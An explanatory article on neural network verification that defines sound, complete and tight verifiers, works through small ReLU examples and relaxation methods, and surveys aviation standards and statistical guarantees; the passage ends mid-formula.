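# Soundness, completeness and tightness in neural network verification

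## What a verifier proves, and what sound, complete and tight mean

Neural network verification belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and tries to prove that it behaves acceptably on every input in a given region, such as every slightly altered copy of a photograph. Testing cannot prove this, because a test set is finite and the region contains, for practical purposes, infinitely many inputs. A network may therefore pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

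Computing every output a large network can produce over a region usually takes too long. Most verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of these outputs and possibly others. If this set contains nothing unacceptable, the network is safe on the region. If it contains an unacceptable output, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output.

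### The verification problem

A network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. A neuron is one such sum together with its activation. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

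A verification problem has three ingredients: the network f, a region X of inputs, and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the claim to be proved as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y.

An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this scheme to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It proved, among other things, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Here X is the set of sensor readings in which the other aircraft is that far away, and Y is the set of outputs that give that advisory.

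The usual case, and the running case from here on, is robustness to small input changes. A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Take an input x₀ that the network assigns to the correct class c. The network is robust at x₀ if it assigns class c to every input within a distance ε of x₀. Researchers mostly measure that distance in one of two ways:

- the ℓ∞ region contains every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each coordinate i;
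- the ℓ2 region contains every x with √(Σᵢ (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)²) ≤ ε.

The ℓ∞ region is a box, in which every pixel of an image may change by up to ε regardless of the others. The ℓ2 region is a ball, which limits the total change. The same ε allows very different changes in the two regions. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner of the ℓ∞ box lies at an ordinary (ℓ2) distance of 28ε from the centre, so we can infer little about one region from a result for the other. Liu and colleagues note that ℓ∞ is a common choice because the box's flat sides can be written as linear constraints.

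The margin at x is the score of class c minus the highest score among the other classes. The network is robust exactly when its smallest margin over the whole region, its true worst case, is above zero. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) shows that any property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "or" can be handled the same way, by adding a few layers to the end of the network so that the property depends on the sign of one minimum. A verifier only has to prove that this minimum is above zero, not find its exact value.

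### The three answers

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". "Holds" means it has found a proof. "Violated" should come with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. No comparable check exists for "holds", because it is a statement about infinitely many inputs. Bunel and colleagues stress that a verifier has to prove that no counterexample can exist, not merely fail to find one.

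"Unknown" covers everything else, including, in practice, running out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, define a task as a network, a property and a time limit, and the competition gives zero points for both a timeout and an "unknown". Its task files describe the counterexample rather than the property, so "unsat" means that no input fits the description and the property holds, while "sat" means that the property is violated.

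### Sound, complete, tight

A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it answers "holds" for every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the same definitions and shows that a proof about a network's exact arithmetic may not carry over to the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. The definitions do not depend on which arithmetic is used.

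A program can have either property without the other. One that always answers "unknown" is sound, because it never wrongly answers "holds", but it is useless. A program can also be complete but unsound if it relies on an attack, such as the widely used PGD (projected gradient descent). PGD starts near x₀, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the margin, and moves it back into the region whenever it leaves. Any violation it finds is genuine. Suppose a program runs this attack and reports "holds" whenever it finds no violation. The program is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because a true property has no violations and the program therefore always reports "holds". It is unsound because the attack can miss a counterexample.

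Tightness is how close a verifier's proven bound lies to the network's true worst case, and the distance between the two is the gap. A sound verifier's bound is never more optimistic than the true worst case. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats the network's computation as a list of constraints and replaces each nonlinear one with a looser constraint that is easier to solve. This replacement is called a relaxation. Every real run of the network still satisfies the looser constraints, so the minimum over the relaxed set cannot be higher than the true minimum. A positive relaxed minimum therefore proves robustness, but a negative one doesn't settle whether the network is robust.

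A verifier with a loose bound fails to certify some robust inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that the set of inputs a relaxed verifier certifies depends on the tightness of its bound, and that the robust inputs it misses are unobservable. The verifier's output alone doesn't distinguish a robust input with a loose bound from a vulnerable input. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, is therefore a lower bound on the network's true robustness, not an estimate of it.

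### A worked example: the larger of two numbers

A network with a single ReLU is enough to show all of this. Let

f(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), with x and y each between 0 and 1.

When x is larger than y, the ReLU returns x − y and the sum is x. Otherwise the ReLU returns 0 and the sum is y. So the network computes max(x, y), and its true maximum over the square is 1. Here the goal is an upper bound on a maximum instead of a lower bound on a minimum, which changes only the sign.

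The input to the ReLU, x − y, ranges from −1 to 1. A ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive within the region is called an unstable neuron, and unstable neurons are what make verification difficult. If the region were instead x from 0.6 to 1 and y from 0 to 0.5, x − y would never fall below 0.1, so the ReLU would output its input unchanged and the network would be linear over that region.

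Interval bound propagation, the loosest common method, computes a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Here y is between 0 and 1 and x − y is between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − y) is between 0 and 1, and the proven upper bound on the sum is 2. The method bounds the two terms separately, ignoring that both depend on y. To reach 2, y and x − y would both have to equal 1, which would require x = 2, outside its range.

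The triangle relaxation keeps part of that connection. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU by the smallest triangle that contains it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give its upper edge for an input z between −1 and 1 as ½(z + 1). Substituting x − y for z gives

f(x, y) ≤ y + ½(x − y + 1) = ½(x + y + 1) ≤ 1.5,

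with equality at x = y = 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, derive the same figure of 3/2. At that corner the real ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, while the triangle allows any value up to ½, and this half is the entire error.

Splitting the ReLU into its two cases gives an upper bound of exactly 1. Where x ≥ y, the ReLU passes its input through, so f = y + (x − y) = x, which is at most 1. Where x ≤ y, the ReLU returns 0, so f = y, which is also at most 1. The first case depends on cancelling y against −y. Plain intervals, which bound y and x − y separately, would still return 2 there, so splitting a neuron helps only if the bounding method keeps track of linear terms.

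| Property | True? | Intervals (bound 2) | Triangle (bound 1.5) | Splitting (bound 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output below 1.75 | yes | unknown | holds | holds |
| output below 1.25 | yes | unknown | unknown | holds |
| output below 0.9 | no | unknown | unknown | violated, e.g. at x = 1, y = 0 |

All three methods are sound, and none of them gives a wrong answer in the table. The gap is 1 for intervals and 0.5 for the triangle. "Output below t" is true for every t above 1, and the triangle proves it for every t above 1.5. The triangle's gap is the range of thresholds in between, where the property is true but the triangle cannot prove it. The gap matters only if the threshold of interest falls in that range, so the triangle can prove the property at 1.75 but not at 1.25.

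A verifier can also split the input region instead of the neuron. Here it can cut the square into 25 smaller squares with sides of 0.2 and apply plain intervals to each. The highest bound over all 25 is 1.2, so even the crudest method proves "output below 1.25". A fine enough grid would prove any true threshold, but the verifier would have more squares to bound. Splitting a problem into cases and bounding each, until every case is proved or one yields a counterexample, is called branch and bound. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers recover completeness this way, combining fast linear bounds that may be too loose on their own with splits of the input region or of unstable neurons.

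### Two meanings of "complete"

The bound of 1.2 is not exact, yet it decides the question. Papers disagree on whether that is enough for completeness. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, whereas Mao and colleagues require exact bounds in all cases. Baader and colleagues treat the two requirements as the same. This is nearly right for a method that can decide every threshold, because it can find the true maximum to any accuracy by checking whether the output stays below 1.5, then below 1.25, and continuing to halve the interval. For a single question, however, the requirements differ, since a verifier may stop as soon as its bound clears the threshold. In what follows, "complete" means confirming every true property, and "exact" describes a bound that equals the true worst case. Theorems about the incompleteness of relaxations are mostly about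 exact bounds, so a relaxation can still settle a particular question, as the triangle does at 1.75.

Some papers define "complete" differently. Liu and colleagues call a solver complete only if it never returns "unknown" and is always right when it returns "violated". They add the second condition because some tools return "violated" whenever the over-approximation reaches outside Y, a case that counts as "unknown" in the terms used here. Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into unsound, incomplete and complete, so a complete algorithm in their scheme is also sound.

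### Why exact answers are expensive

The max network has one unstable neuron and therefore two cases. Each further unstable neuron doubles the number of possible cases, so k unstable neurons give up to 2ᵏ cases, each a linear problem that is easy to solve alone. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, which would mean about 10⁹⁰ cases if all were unstable. Their solver, Reluplex, could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search. Even so, Salman and colleagues report that finding the smallest harmful change to one input of a network this size can take several hours.

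Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample is a problem of this kind, so better engineering cannot remove the difficulty in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Their proof builds a network from an instance of 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one of a clause's three terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds these up over n clauses, so it can output n exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution.

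Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the argument and repaired them. One flaw was that the part of the network meant to force its inputs close to 0 or 1 did not do so. Another was the assumption that a counterexample can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead use as a certificate the list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass their input through. Once that list is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hardness therefore comes from choosing which ReLUs are active, and the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with just one layer.

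Approximation is also hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, cites a similar result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify a constant fraction of the radius ε at which the network is truly robust. A fast verifier can therefore be sound, but it cannot be guaranteed to be tight in general.

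These are worst-case results, so particular networks and regions can still be easy. A smaller region tends to leave fewer neurons unstable, and a tighter bound lets the verifier settle a case earlier, without splitting it further. Tightness therefore also matters for complete verifiers because it affects their running time, although a tighter bound usually takes longer to compute for each case.

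## Why safety work accepts "unknown" but not a false "safe"

A fast verifier cannot be tight on every network, so it will fail to prove or refute some properties. For these, it can return "unknown" or return "holds" without a proof. Safety engineers prefer "unknown", because failing to confirm a true property has very different consequences from reporting that a false one holds.

When a verifier wrongly reports that a property holds, engineers stop looking for a failure they believe is impossible, and they may base later decisions on the result, such as leaving out a backup system. An "unknown" for a property that does hold wastes effort, but the property remains open for investigation.

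### An example with invented figures

In this invented example, a safety team writes down 1,000 properties of a network. Of these, 900 are true and 100 are false, but the team does not know which. Verifier A is sound and proves 600 of the true properties. Verifier B returns "holds" for 890 of the true properties and 5 of the false ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, neither verifier returns counterexamples.

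| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | 600 | 895 |
| false properties among them | 0 | 5 |
| "unknown" | 400 | 105 |
| false properties among them | 100 | 95 |

B saves the team 295 investigations. With A, however, every hazard is among the 400 properties the team still has to investigate. With B, five hazards are among the 895 properties the team considers settled, and B's output doesn't distinguish them from the other 890. The team could find them only by rechecking all 895 by other means, and B would then save no work.

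B saves 295 investigations but misses five hazards. If every investigation costs the same and always finds the truth, A is the better choice when one missed hazard costs more than 295/5 = 59 investigations. A missed hazard in an aircraft easily costs that much, but one in an app that sorts holiday photographs may not. On these figures, B would rank above A in the annual competition, where Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

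Real investigations also miss some hazards. If they miss a share m of the hazards they examine, A leaves 100m hazards undetected on average and B leaves 95m + 5. B leaves 5(1 − m) more, so A is safer at any m below 1. With m at 10%, A leaves 10 hazards undetected and B leaves 14.5.

This comparison assumes that the team investigates 400 properties as carefully as it would investigate 105. If the team misses 10% of the hazards on A's longer list but only 2% of those on B's, A leaves 10 hazards and B leaves about 7. A sound verifier that answers "unknown" too often can therefore lead to a less safe system than an unsound one.

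### What engineers can do with an "unknown"

The obvious next step after an "unknown" is to search for a counterexample with a PGD attack or a simulation. If the search finds one, the team knows that the property fails. If it finds nothing, the team has some evidence for the property but not a proof.

Engineers can also restrict the region in which the system may operate. In the max network described earlier, the triangle relaxation could not prove that the output stays below 1.25 when both inputs range from 0 to 1. If the inputs range only from 0 to 0.75, the same calculation gives an upper bound of ½(0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 1.125, which proves the property. But the system must then detect inputs outside the smaller region and handle them in some other way.

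A runtime monitor checks an unproved network's decisions during operation. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, on a collision-avoidance system. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance manoeuvre. Separate software predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the proposals and selects which one to follow. The demonstration included a deliberately defective network. Such a system needs little assurance about the network, but the monitor and the backup planner must be proved safe instead.

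The remaining option is to redesign the system. For simple systems, Cofer suggests rounding the inputs to values that occur in the training data, which reduces or removes the need to know how the network behaves between those values. Engineers can also retrain the network on the inputs that caused trouble and run the verifier again.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Civil aviation has the most developed rules on this subject. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. *Relation to safety standards*, a page by the analysis tool vendor AbsInt, quotes the guidance that a formal analysis must be sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". The definition sets no minimum for how many true properties the method must prove.

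Soundness matters here because a formal proof may replace other evidence, while an unsound tool could at best add to the tests. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, explained that under the draft, formal methods used "for credit" in certification have to be "at least as good as" the conventional approach. According to AbsInt, sound methods can fully satisfy some verification objectives, but other objectives need additional checks.

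In 2012, NASA commissioned the study that *DO-333 Case Studies* introduces, because it expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 gives. In another project, on qualifying formal-methods tools for use in certification, NASA contractors assessed theoretical soundness issues in three categories of tools. A developer who relies on a verifier's "holds" therefore also has to justify trusting the verifier, and tests of neural network verifiers have found cases in which that trust was misplaced.

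These documents concern conventional software and fit neural networks badly. Cofer points out that a few tests are enough to exercise all the code of a network, so engineers can learn nothing about unintended behaviour from the usual measure of test coverage. They also cannot trace an individual weight back to a requirement, as they can with a line of ordinary code. This is one reason aviation bodies are interested in proofs about networks.

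The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, now in its second issue. The paper covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and EASA presents it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. Verification researchers use "robustness" to mean robustness to small input changes, such as sensor noise. In the paper's aviation vocabulary, that is mostly called "stability", and "robustness" means acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions such as snow or fog.

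EASA asks applicants to verify stability over the whole operational design domain, the full range of conditions the component is designed for. For robustness, it calls formal methods promising but currently "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using them to find inputs that make the network fail and adding those inputs to the training data, which requires genuine counterexamples but not soundness. EASA is firmer about a later step, when developers convert the trained network into the program that runs on the aircraft. It expects applicants to need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the network has kept its properties after this conversion.

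Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite the first issue of the concept paper as advocating formal methods as a means of compliance. The second issue is more cautious, at least on robustness, and so is EASA's work with Collins Aerospace. Their 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) applied formal methods to a network that supports aircraft maintenance. EASA's summary concludes that these methods can help to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle large models. The report does not recommend a particular tool.

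Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), gives a method for applying formal methods to neural networks. It lists an inconclusive result alongside a proof and a counterexample, so "unknown" is a normal outcome under the standard, not a tool malfunction. A stability claim must hold throughout a stated domain, not just on a set of examples, and the developer must specify both the domain and the range of outputs.

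EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 responds to the EU AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. EASA bases this rulemaking on the second issue of the concept paper, so the objectives described above are a reasonable guide to its direction.

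The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's own listing gives a target of 31 December 2026. In the outline that Cofer presented in 2023, developers have to show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour by examining how it responds to unfamiliar inputs, small disturbances and inputs near the edge of its domain.

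### Two cases from aviation

Collision avoidance suits verification because the network has few inputs and each has a meaning, such as a distance or a speed. ISO/IEC uses it as an example of a system for which developers can state global properties, which cover all valid inputs. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so defining which images are valid is much harder. The best-known collision-avoidance example is ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft whose prototype networks Katz and colleagues verified. EASA chose it as one of three use cases for MLEAP, its research project on approving machine learning.

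Cofer and two colleagues analysed a different collision-avoidance network, which Boeing had developed. They used Marabou, a solver-based verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Cofer reports that it proved the network always turns its own aircraft away, as expected, when the two aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. It also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An engineer can rely on the proof for the first type of encounter and knows that the second needs a redesign or a backup.

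The network in the ForMuLA project estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than in collision avoidance. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wanted to prove that the estimate is stable and that it changes in the right direction as the bearing deteriorates. These requirements are global, since they should hold for any bearing at any time.

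The team could not efficiently verify the global requirements for the deep convolutional network with existing tools, so it replaced each requirement with a set of local properties, one for the neighbourhood of each point in the test data. It first tried to prove these properties by abstract interpretation, a family of methods that compute over-approximations, and then searched for counterexamples by simulation.

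The global requirements would have remained open even if the verifier had proved every local property and returned no "unknown" answers. A finite set of neighbourhoods leaves gaps, and the network could violate the requirements on a bearing whose readings fall into one of them. No verifier checked the step from local to global properties. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work both the evidence that reducing the global requirements to local properties is adequate and a mathematical bound on the error this introduces.

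### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. If the team that examined the Boeing network had checked only aircraft flying in the same direction, it would have obtained a correct proof and missed the fault with oncoming aircraft. Cofer lists completeness of requirements as an open problem for machine learning in aviation, and a better verifier cannot solve it.

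Rounding error is a further limit, as Szász and colleagues showed. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. But in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would correctly prove that the function never decreases, yet the running code would violate that property. The difference is tiny, but it can matter when a proof has little margin. EASA expects developers to check the properties again after implementation, which addresses this problem.

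### Statistical guarantees

Engineers can give up certainty in a more controlled way than verifier B does, most simply by testing the network on random inputs. If 10,000 independent random inputs produce no failure, the team can be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below 0.07%. This bound holds for a network of any size, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. It does not rule out a rare failure that an attacker could search for.

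Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that covers such an attacker. It builds a new classifier around the network: it adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the network returns that class for a noisy copy. If p is above ½, no change to the input with an ℓ2 size below

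σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The formula is a theorem and holds with certainty, but nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The program instead estimates a lower bound on p from random samples, and there is a small probability α, often 0.001, that this bound is too high. With α at 0.001, we expect at most one false certificate for this reason in 1,000 attempts to certify an input.

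Verifier B also makes few mistakes, with 5 wrong answers out of 895. But the team could calculate that rate only if it already knew which properties were false, and the rate might be quite different for the next network. With smoothing, the user chooses the error probability in advance and can reduce it by drawing more samples. Safety engineers already accept stated failure probabilities for hardware, but they still have to decide whether the probability smoothing gives is low enough for the hazard.

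Smoothing scales to very large networks because it only has to run them, not analyse them. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the deployed system has to use the smoothed version. Certifying one input can take many thousands of runs, and the network has to remain accurate on noisy inputs. The formula above covers only ℓ2 changes, whereas many verification problems use an ℓ∞ region.

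According to ISO/IEC, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. ISO/IEC treats formal methods as a complement to other methods. The ForMuLA project also combined statistical and formal methods, using the former to check data quality and the latter to verify properties of the network.

### The price of incompleteness

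"Unknown" is still not a good answer, and some tools return it, or run out of time, on nearly every problem. Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code. These tools check the code that actually runs, which is the right thing to verify, but on average they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. They gave no verdict on the remaining 86% or so, and about one in five of the verdicts they did give was wrong.

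A sound and complete verifier is preferable to an incomplete one when it finishes in the time available. In the invented example, it would prove all 900 true properties and refute the other 100, leaving the team no "unknown" answers to investigate. But such tools often do not finish. Manino and colleagues write that the best neural network verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, but that networks of more than a few million are still a challenge. Cofer judged in 2023 that only networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs could meet the objectives for the most critical functions, and that complex networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet them.

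The safety argument therefore depends on the verifier being sound, but it holds even if the verifier is incomplete. If verifier A could prove 850 properties instead of 600 and remain sound, the team would have 150 left to investigate instead of 400, and those 150 would still include all 100 hazards. Tighter bounds are the main way to prove more properties while remaining sound.

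## The main methods and which are provably tighter

The tightness of a verifier's bound depends mostly on how it approximates each unstable ReLU. The weighted sums between the ReLUs are linear, and Mao and colleagues note that every common convex relaxation except interval bound propagation represents them exactly. The methods that need the least computation use only the range of a ReLU's input. Methods that need more computation also use the individual inputs to the weighted sum that feeds the ReLU, or the behaviour of other neurons.

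### Four ways to relax one ReLU

Let z be the input of a ReLU, r = ReLU(z) its output and [l, u] the range of z, with l < 0 < u. The graph of r against z runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (u, u). Each relaxation is a region that contains this graph. Let λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the line from (l, 0) to (u, u).

| Relaxation | Constraints | Shape | Area if l = −1, u = 3 |
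|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ r ≤ u | box | 12 |
| Zonotope | λz ≤ r ≤ λ(z − l) | parallelogram | 3 |
| Linear bounds with lower slope α | αz ≤ r ≤ λ(z − l) | area between two lines | 6 for α = 0, 2 for α = 1 |
| Triangle | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ λ(z − l) | triangle | 1.5 |

The interval box does not depend on z, so it allows r = u even when z is negative. The other three share an upper edge, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The zonotope's lower edge is a parallel line through the origin. Fast-Lin and DeepZ use this shape. Its advantage is that one linear expression and an error term of known size describe each neuron.

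CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, drop the requirement that the edges be parallel. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so any such α gives a sound lower bound. The triangle keeps both extreme lower lines, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, and is the smallest convex region that contains the bent line.

The quality of the bound depends on how far the region extends beyond the ReLU in the direction that affects the property. This depends on the rest of the network, so a smaller area does not guarantee a better bound.

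### Backward substitution

A verifier can bound the output by algebra using one upper and one lower line per neuron. It starts at the output and works backward layer by layer, replacing neurons with their lines, until the expression contains only the network's inputs.

A small network shows the steps. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, use a pair of neurons with two inputs, which here lie between −1 and 1:

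r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

A third neuron, r₃ = ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1), takes r₁ and r₂ as inputs and produces the network's output. The sum r₁ + r₂ always equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, so it never exceeds 2, and the true maximum of the output is 1.

The verifier first needs a range for the input of every ReLU. For the first two neurons this is [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and the upper line is ½(z + 2). The third neuron's input is z₃ = r₁ + r₂ − 1. Putting the upper lines in place of r₁ and r₂ gives z₃ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, and the lower lines with α = 0 give z₃ ≥ −1. The range is therefore [−1, 2], and λ = ⅔. Now the verifier can bound the output:

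1. Replace r₃ by its upper line: r₃ ≤ ⅔(z₃ + 1).
2. Substitute the definition of z₃, which loses nothing: r₃ ≤ ⅔(r₁ + r₂).
3. Replace r₁ and r₂ by their upper lines: r₃ ≤ ⅔(½(x₁ + x₂ + 2) + ½(x₁ − x₂ + 2)) = ⅔(x₁ + 2).
4. Insert the worst input, x₁ = 1: r₃ ≤ 2.

All coefficients here are positive. If a neuron has a negative coefficient, the verifier uses its lower line instead, because a smaller value of that neuron makes the total larger. For a lower bound on the output, the verifier uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones.

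In step 3 the two terms in x₂ cancel. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this cancellation and gives 3. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) points out that the procedure finds the exact optimum of the relaxed problem when each neuron has one upper and one lower line. The whole gap between 2 and 1 therefore comes from the lines.

One backward pass takes about as much compute as running the network once. But the verifier needs a range for each neuron before it can draw that neuron's lines, and computing each range takes another backward pass. Salman and colleagues note that a practical network may need millions of these smaller bounds. One shortcut is to compute the ranges of hidden neurons with interval arithmetic and use the backward pass only for the output.

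In the example, intervals put r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 2, so z₃ lies in [−1, 3] instead of [−1, 2]. This raises λ to ¾, and the same four steps now give r₃ ≤ ¾(x₁ + 2) ≤ 2.25. A wider range lifts the upper line, which widens the ranges and lifts the lines in the next layer. A wider range can also make a stable neuron look unstable, so the verifier relaxes a neuron it could have treated exactly. In a deep network these errors build up from layer to layer, and using a tight method in the last layers cannot undo them.

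### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN and DeepPoly usually set α to 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller region, so α is 1 when u is larger than −l and 0 when it is smaller. This rule is quick but can give a loose bound. For a ReLU with input range [−1, 3], it sets α = 1, which makes the lower line z itself and gives a lower bound of −1 on the ReLU's output. Interval arithmetic gives the correct lower bound of 0.

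The best slope also depends on what the verifier is bounding. Suppose z ranges over [−1, 1] and the verifier wants a lower bound on ReLU(z) − ½z, whose true minimum is 0. The slope α = ½ gives 0, but α = 0 and α = 1 both give −½. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) argues more generally that choosing the best lines for each neuron separately need not give the best final bound, and that the verifier should search for the parameters of all the lines together.

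α-CROWN does this for the slopes. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, describe its treatment of a layer in three steps: compute the range of each ReLU input from the layers before it, replace each ReLU by a line that depends on α, and pass the resulting bound backwards. The verifier then adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 is valid, so it can stop at any time and still have a sound result. The price is that one backward pass becomes many, typically tens of them.

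### The triangle as a linear program

The triangle has two lower lines, so there is no single line to substitute. Instead, the verifier gives every neuron's constraints to a linear programming solver, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The solver can in effect use a different mix of the two lower lines at each neuron.

Given the ranges [l, u], no method that relaxes each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input, can give a tighter bound than this program. Every convex region that contains the bent line also contains the triangle. The other methods therefore optimise over a set that contains this program's, so their worst case is at least as bad.

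The theorem applies only when the methods use the same ranges. In the example above, a triangle program that takes its ranges from intervals gives 2.25, whereas backward substitution, which takes less computation, gives 2 because its own ranges are tighter. α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than a triangle program for this reason, when it optimises the slopes for the hidden neurons' ranges as well as those for the output.

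The program grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but general-purpose solvers are still slow. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per image on a four-core processor for networks with a few hundred neurons. Li, Song and Li (2026) note in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that these solvers typically run on the CPU, while modern verifiers bound thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

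Specialised solvers avoid this by working on the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the solver can improve the multipliers on a GPU and stop once the bound is good enough. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to the triangle relaxation and to the tighter relaxation described next.

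### Using all of a neuron's inputs

In the network for max(x, y), the ReLU receives z = x − y. The triangle depends only on z, which is 0 at both the corner x = y = 1 and the centre x = y = ½, so it allows r to be as large as ½ at both points.

Any convex relaxation has to allow this at the centre, because the centre lies halfway between (1, 0), where r is 1, and (0, 1), where r is 0. The corner does not lie between any other points of the square, so a relaxation that keeps x and y separate can require r = 0 there. This removes the entire error in the triangle's bound of 1.5.

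Tjandraatmadja and colleagues worked out the tightest relaxation of this type. Take a neuron r = ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs each have a known range. Let Lᵢ be the end of input i's range at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest, and Uᵢ the other end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at Lᵢ and the rest are at Uᵢ. The lower constraints are still r ≥ 0 and r ≥ w·x + b. In place of the single upper line there is a family of upper bounds,

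r ≤ Σᵢ∈I wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),

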